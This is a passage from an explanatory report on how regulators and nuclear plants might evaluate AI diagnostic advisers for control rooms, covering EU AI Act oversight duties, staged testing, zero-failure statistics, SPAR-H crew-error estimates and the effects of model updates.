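The NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts published a joint paper on AI principles in September 2024, but it doesn't set out specific regulatory steps. Nextgov reports that the paper stresses security, data and agreed technical standards, though Dennis acknowledged that few such standards exist. He advised companies to start from the safety and engineering principles that regulators already use to license nuclear plants, and to consider human and organisational factors.

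The IAEA's 2025 report on deploying AI is broader. It recommends managing an AI system throughout its life, and covers design, development, deployment and quality monitoring afterwards. It also discusses graded approaches, in which the amount of scrutiny depends on the risk. The report isn't a safety standard, and its guidance doesn't represent a consensus of the agency's member states.

The RegLab exercise came closest to applying such principles to a monitoring tool. According to Nuclear News, its participants worked on their mock safety case in two workshops and saw potential for earlier detection and lower costs. They recommended independent checks of the data and tight limits to keep the AI from being used in conditions outside its training.

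For decisions with serious consequences, the participants wanted fixed rules or physics models to corroborate the AI's output, or the AI to serve only as a supplement to conventional analysis. They concluded that being able to explain the output was not enough. They also saw a legal complication in letting regulators see live plant data, because people might begin to expect regulators to act on it, which could make the plant's own responsibility less clear.

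The NRC has worked through a similar case in a tabletop project with Argonne and Sandia National Laboratories. They made a preliminary safety analysis of condition monitoring based on machine learning and presented a draft report in March 2026. One presenter, Rick Vilim, helped develop PRO-AID. *Me, Myself, and AI* (2026), the NRC's programme for a conference session that month, also lists a talk by NRC psychologist Stephanie Morrow on human factors in AI for plant operations. This work prepares the NRC to review such tools, but it doesn't test them with operating crews.

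### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Besides its nuclear rules, the EU has a general law on AI, the AI Act. The Act's strictest duties apply mainly to uses it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Its introductory text gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example, so a monitoring tool may qualify even if it controls no equipment.

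A program that monitors a ventilation fan for the maintenance department would probably fall outside this definition. The leak monitor is harder to classify. It is meant to reveal a loss of cooling water, which sounds like a safety function, but the plant's alarms and leakage limits would still work if it failed. The Act also exempts some listed uses that don't materially influence decisions. That exemption fits a control-room adviser poorly, since the adviser is meant to influence the crew's decisions. A supplier of a diagnostic tool for control rooms would be wise to plan for high-risk status.

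Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override the output, or stop the system.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

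A plant could satisfy much of this on paper with a training course and an off switch. But the students in Skitka's study still followed 43% of the wrong instructions after learning about automation bias, so awareness alone is weak evidence of effective oversight. A simulator trial that counted how often crews rejected bad advice would show this much better.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

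### Testing in four stages

None of these rules prescribes a test for an AI adviser, so a plant has to design its own. A sensible approach is to test the tool first where its mistakes are harmless and give it to the crew only after it has done well there.

**Replay of past data.** Engineers run the finished program on old sensor records that they kept out of its training. They feed in the readings in their original order, with the original gaps and delays, so the program never receives information that wasn't available at the time. They then compare its flags with maintenance records. The test takes little effort, and they can repeat it for every new version.

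The number of recorded faults limits what replay can prove. If the records contain 30 faults and the tool detects them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. More readings from the same 30 faults don't lower that limit. If the tool uses a language model, engineers should also run each case several times, because the model's answers can vary.

After tests on old records, the program can run silently beside the crew. It reads live data, but its flags go only to an engineer, who compares them with what the crew noticed. This stage can reveal broken data links and operating states that were missing from the old records. If the program finds a dangerous fault that the crew has missed, the engineer has to tell them, even though this spoils the comparison for that event.

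Silent running measures false alerts much better than missed faults. In six months, the hypothetical centre with 500 machines would collect about 91 false alerts, enough to estimate their rate to within about 20%. It would also have only about six real faults, so even if the program caught all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%.

In simulator trials, some licensed crews work with the tool and others handle the same faults without it. Most of the tool's flags should be correct, because a crew that expects constant errors will behave differently from one that has learned to trust the tool. Researchers plant a few wrong flags, preferably after a long run of correct ones. They should also include a fault that the tool misses and a period when the tool has stopped working.

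A trial should mainly measure what the crew does to the plant and how long it takes, because ratings of trust are a poor guide to behaviour. Before the trial, the plant's managers should decide which results would make them abandon the tool. Otherwise they will be tempted to explain away a bad result after paying for the software.

Such trials are small. If 12 crews each received three wrong flags and accepted about a fifth of them, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%. The actual range is wider because one crew's three responses are not independent. A trial of this size could show that a tool often misleads people, but not that serious mistakes are rare.

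**Monitored use.** The plant first uses the tool on slow trends that its existing alarms also cover, and the crew keeps making its usual checks. Engineers review every flag and set a limit at which they will withdraw the tool. For example, if silent running produced an average of four false flags a month, a month with ten or more would occur by chance only about once in ten years. Reaching ten would be a good reason to suspend the tool and find out what had changed.

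### What a record without failures can prove

The limits above for faults that a program never missed come from one short calculation. Suppose a tool fails in a proportion p of cases. The probability that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the plant needs enough trials to make such a clean record unlikely if the rate were really that high:

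(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, n is 2,995. The table gives approximate numbers for other claims and shows how many trials the plant needs if it sees one failure.

| Failure rate claimed to be below | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

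If a crew could complete six simulator scenarios a day, 3,000 trials would take a full crew 500 days. Using the same crew throughout would break the assumption that the trials are independent, because its members would learn how the tool behaves. Slight variations on one leak also wouldn't count as separate trials. The result would apply only to faults like those in the test, so a plant that left out sensor failures would learn nothing about how the tool handles them.

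Engineers can test the software alone on millions of cases, but only if they can generate realistic ones. Any claim based on these tests therefore also depends on how realistic the simulator is, and Blakely's comparison of detectors showed how much performance can fall on real equipment.

### Ninety-four per cent and one in a million

Bye contrasts AI that gives correct answers 94% of the time with process control, where failure rates are around one in a million. The AI therefore fails about 60,000 times as often. The table shows why this gap is so hard to overcome. Testing could not prove that even a far better AI had closed it, since that would take three million independent trials without a failure.

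The usual reply is that the AI doesn't need to be that reliable if, as Bye explains, the safety claim rests on a conventional system running in parallel.

A hypothetical example shows why this reply is strong. Suppose that bad advice leads a crew to disturb the reactor once in ten years, and that the protection system fails to respond to one disturbance in 100,000. An unprotected disturbance would then happen on average once in a million years (0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.000001 a year), even though the AI is wrong far more often.

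But this assumes that bad advice doesn't lead the crew to interfere with the protection system. At Three Mile Island, emergency cooling started automatically and the crew cut it back. If bad advice led a crew to do something similar in one of every 1,000 disturbances, the plant would lose protection once in 10,000 years, about a hundred times as often as in the first calculation.

The reply therefore works well for a tool that suggests inspecting a pump, but badly for one that might recommend stopping emergency cooling. A plant that relies on this reply should list the actions the tool could prompt and check that none can defeat the conventional protection systems. It could also bar the tool from advising on those systems.

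### Human reliability analysis with an AI adviser

Safety analysts use human reliability analysis to estimate how often a crew would act on such advice. They assign a probability of error to each important task and enter it in the plant's risk model alongside the failure rates of pumps and valves. Bye thinks methods that start from the human's role can still deal with AI, because how people use a technology matters more than how its designers built it. He suspects that AI support may not create kinds of human failure beyond those already known from automation.

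SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, shows what such an analysis might look like. It begins with a 1% chance that a crew gets a diagnosis wrong and multiplies this by factors for conditions such as stress, time and the quality of the displays. A good display halves the probability, and a misleading one multiplies it by 50. Treating a correct AI diagnosis as a good display and a wrong one as a misleading display gives:

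probability of crew error = (1 − q) × 0.005 + q × 0.5

If the AI gets 6% of diagnoses wrong, the crew's probability of error is about 3.5%, more than three times what it would be without the tool. The tool reduces errors only if it gets less than about 1% of diagnoses wrong. If it gets only 0.1% wrong, the crew's probability of error falls to 0.55%.

The 1% threshold is a rough illustration, because the SPAR-H factors describe displays in general and do not come from experiments with AI advice. A crew that checks independent readings may reject a wrong diagnosis more than half the time. Still, the calculation shows that the result depends mainly on how often the tool is wrong and how often the crew follows its wrong advice. Simulator trials with planted errors can measure the latter.

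The analysis also has to allow for dependence between the tool's errors and those of the person checking it. If the errors were independent, a supervisor with a 1% error rate would miss one in 100 of the tool's wrong diagnoses. SPAR-H's formula for high dependence raises this to (1 + 0.01)/2, or about one in two. The rate may be closer to one in two when the supervisor reads the AI's diagnosis before looking at the instruments, so analysts shouldn't count that check as a separate barrier without evidence.

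Analysts should also include the latent failures that a monitoring tool can cause through maintenance. They already model such failures from other causes.

### What an update does to earlier tests

These estimates apply to only one version of the tool. If the supplier retrains the model, changes the prompt or replaces the underlying language model, a clean record over 3,000 trials no longer proves anything about the version in use. The new version may behave mostly the same way, but the plant has to establish that it does.

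Engineers should start by replaying the old cases through both versions. If the versions differ on 40 of 3,000 cases, engineers can examine those 40 closely. Replaying reveals new errors only in situations the old cases cover, so engineers should also add recent faults and run the new version silently for a while. The plant needs to control when updates happen, which may mean running the model on its own computers or having a contract that fixes the version.

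A program that retrains every week changes too often to go through the four stages. The plant could instead test the retraining process, using a fixed set of faults that every new version must detect and automatically returning to the old version if the new one fails. The NRC's July proposal takes a similar approach to safety calculations, since staff would review a plant's process for checking its models instead of each model separately. For a control-room adviser, though, approving the process would not test how the crew uses the tool.

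An update can make the crew perform worse even when the tool improves. Suppose the old version diagnosed 90 out of 100 faults correctly, and its ten errors were all on electrical faults, which the crew had learned to diagnose themselves. Together they got all 100 right. The new version gets 94 right, but its six errors are on pump faults, where the crew has learned to trust it. If they carry on as before, the total falls from 100 to 94. The plant would have to tell operators how the tool's errors had changed and let them practise with the new version on the simulator before using it on shift.
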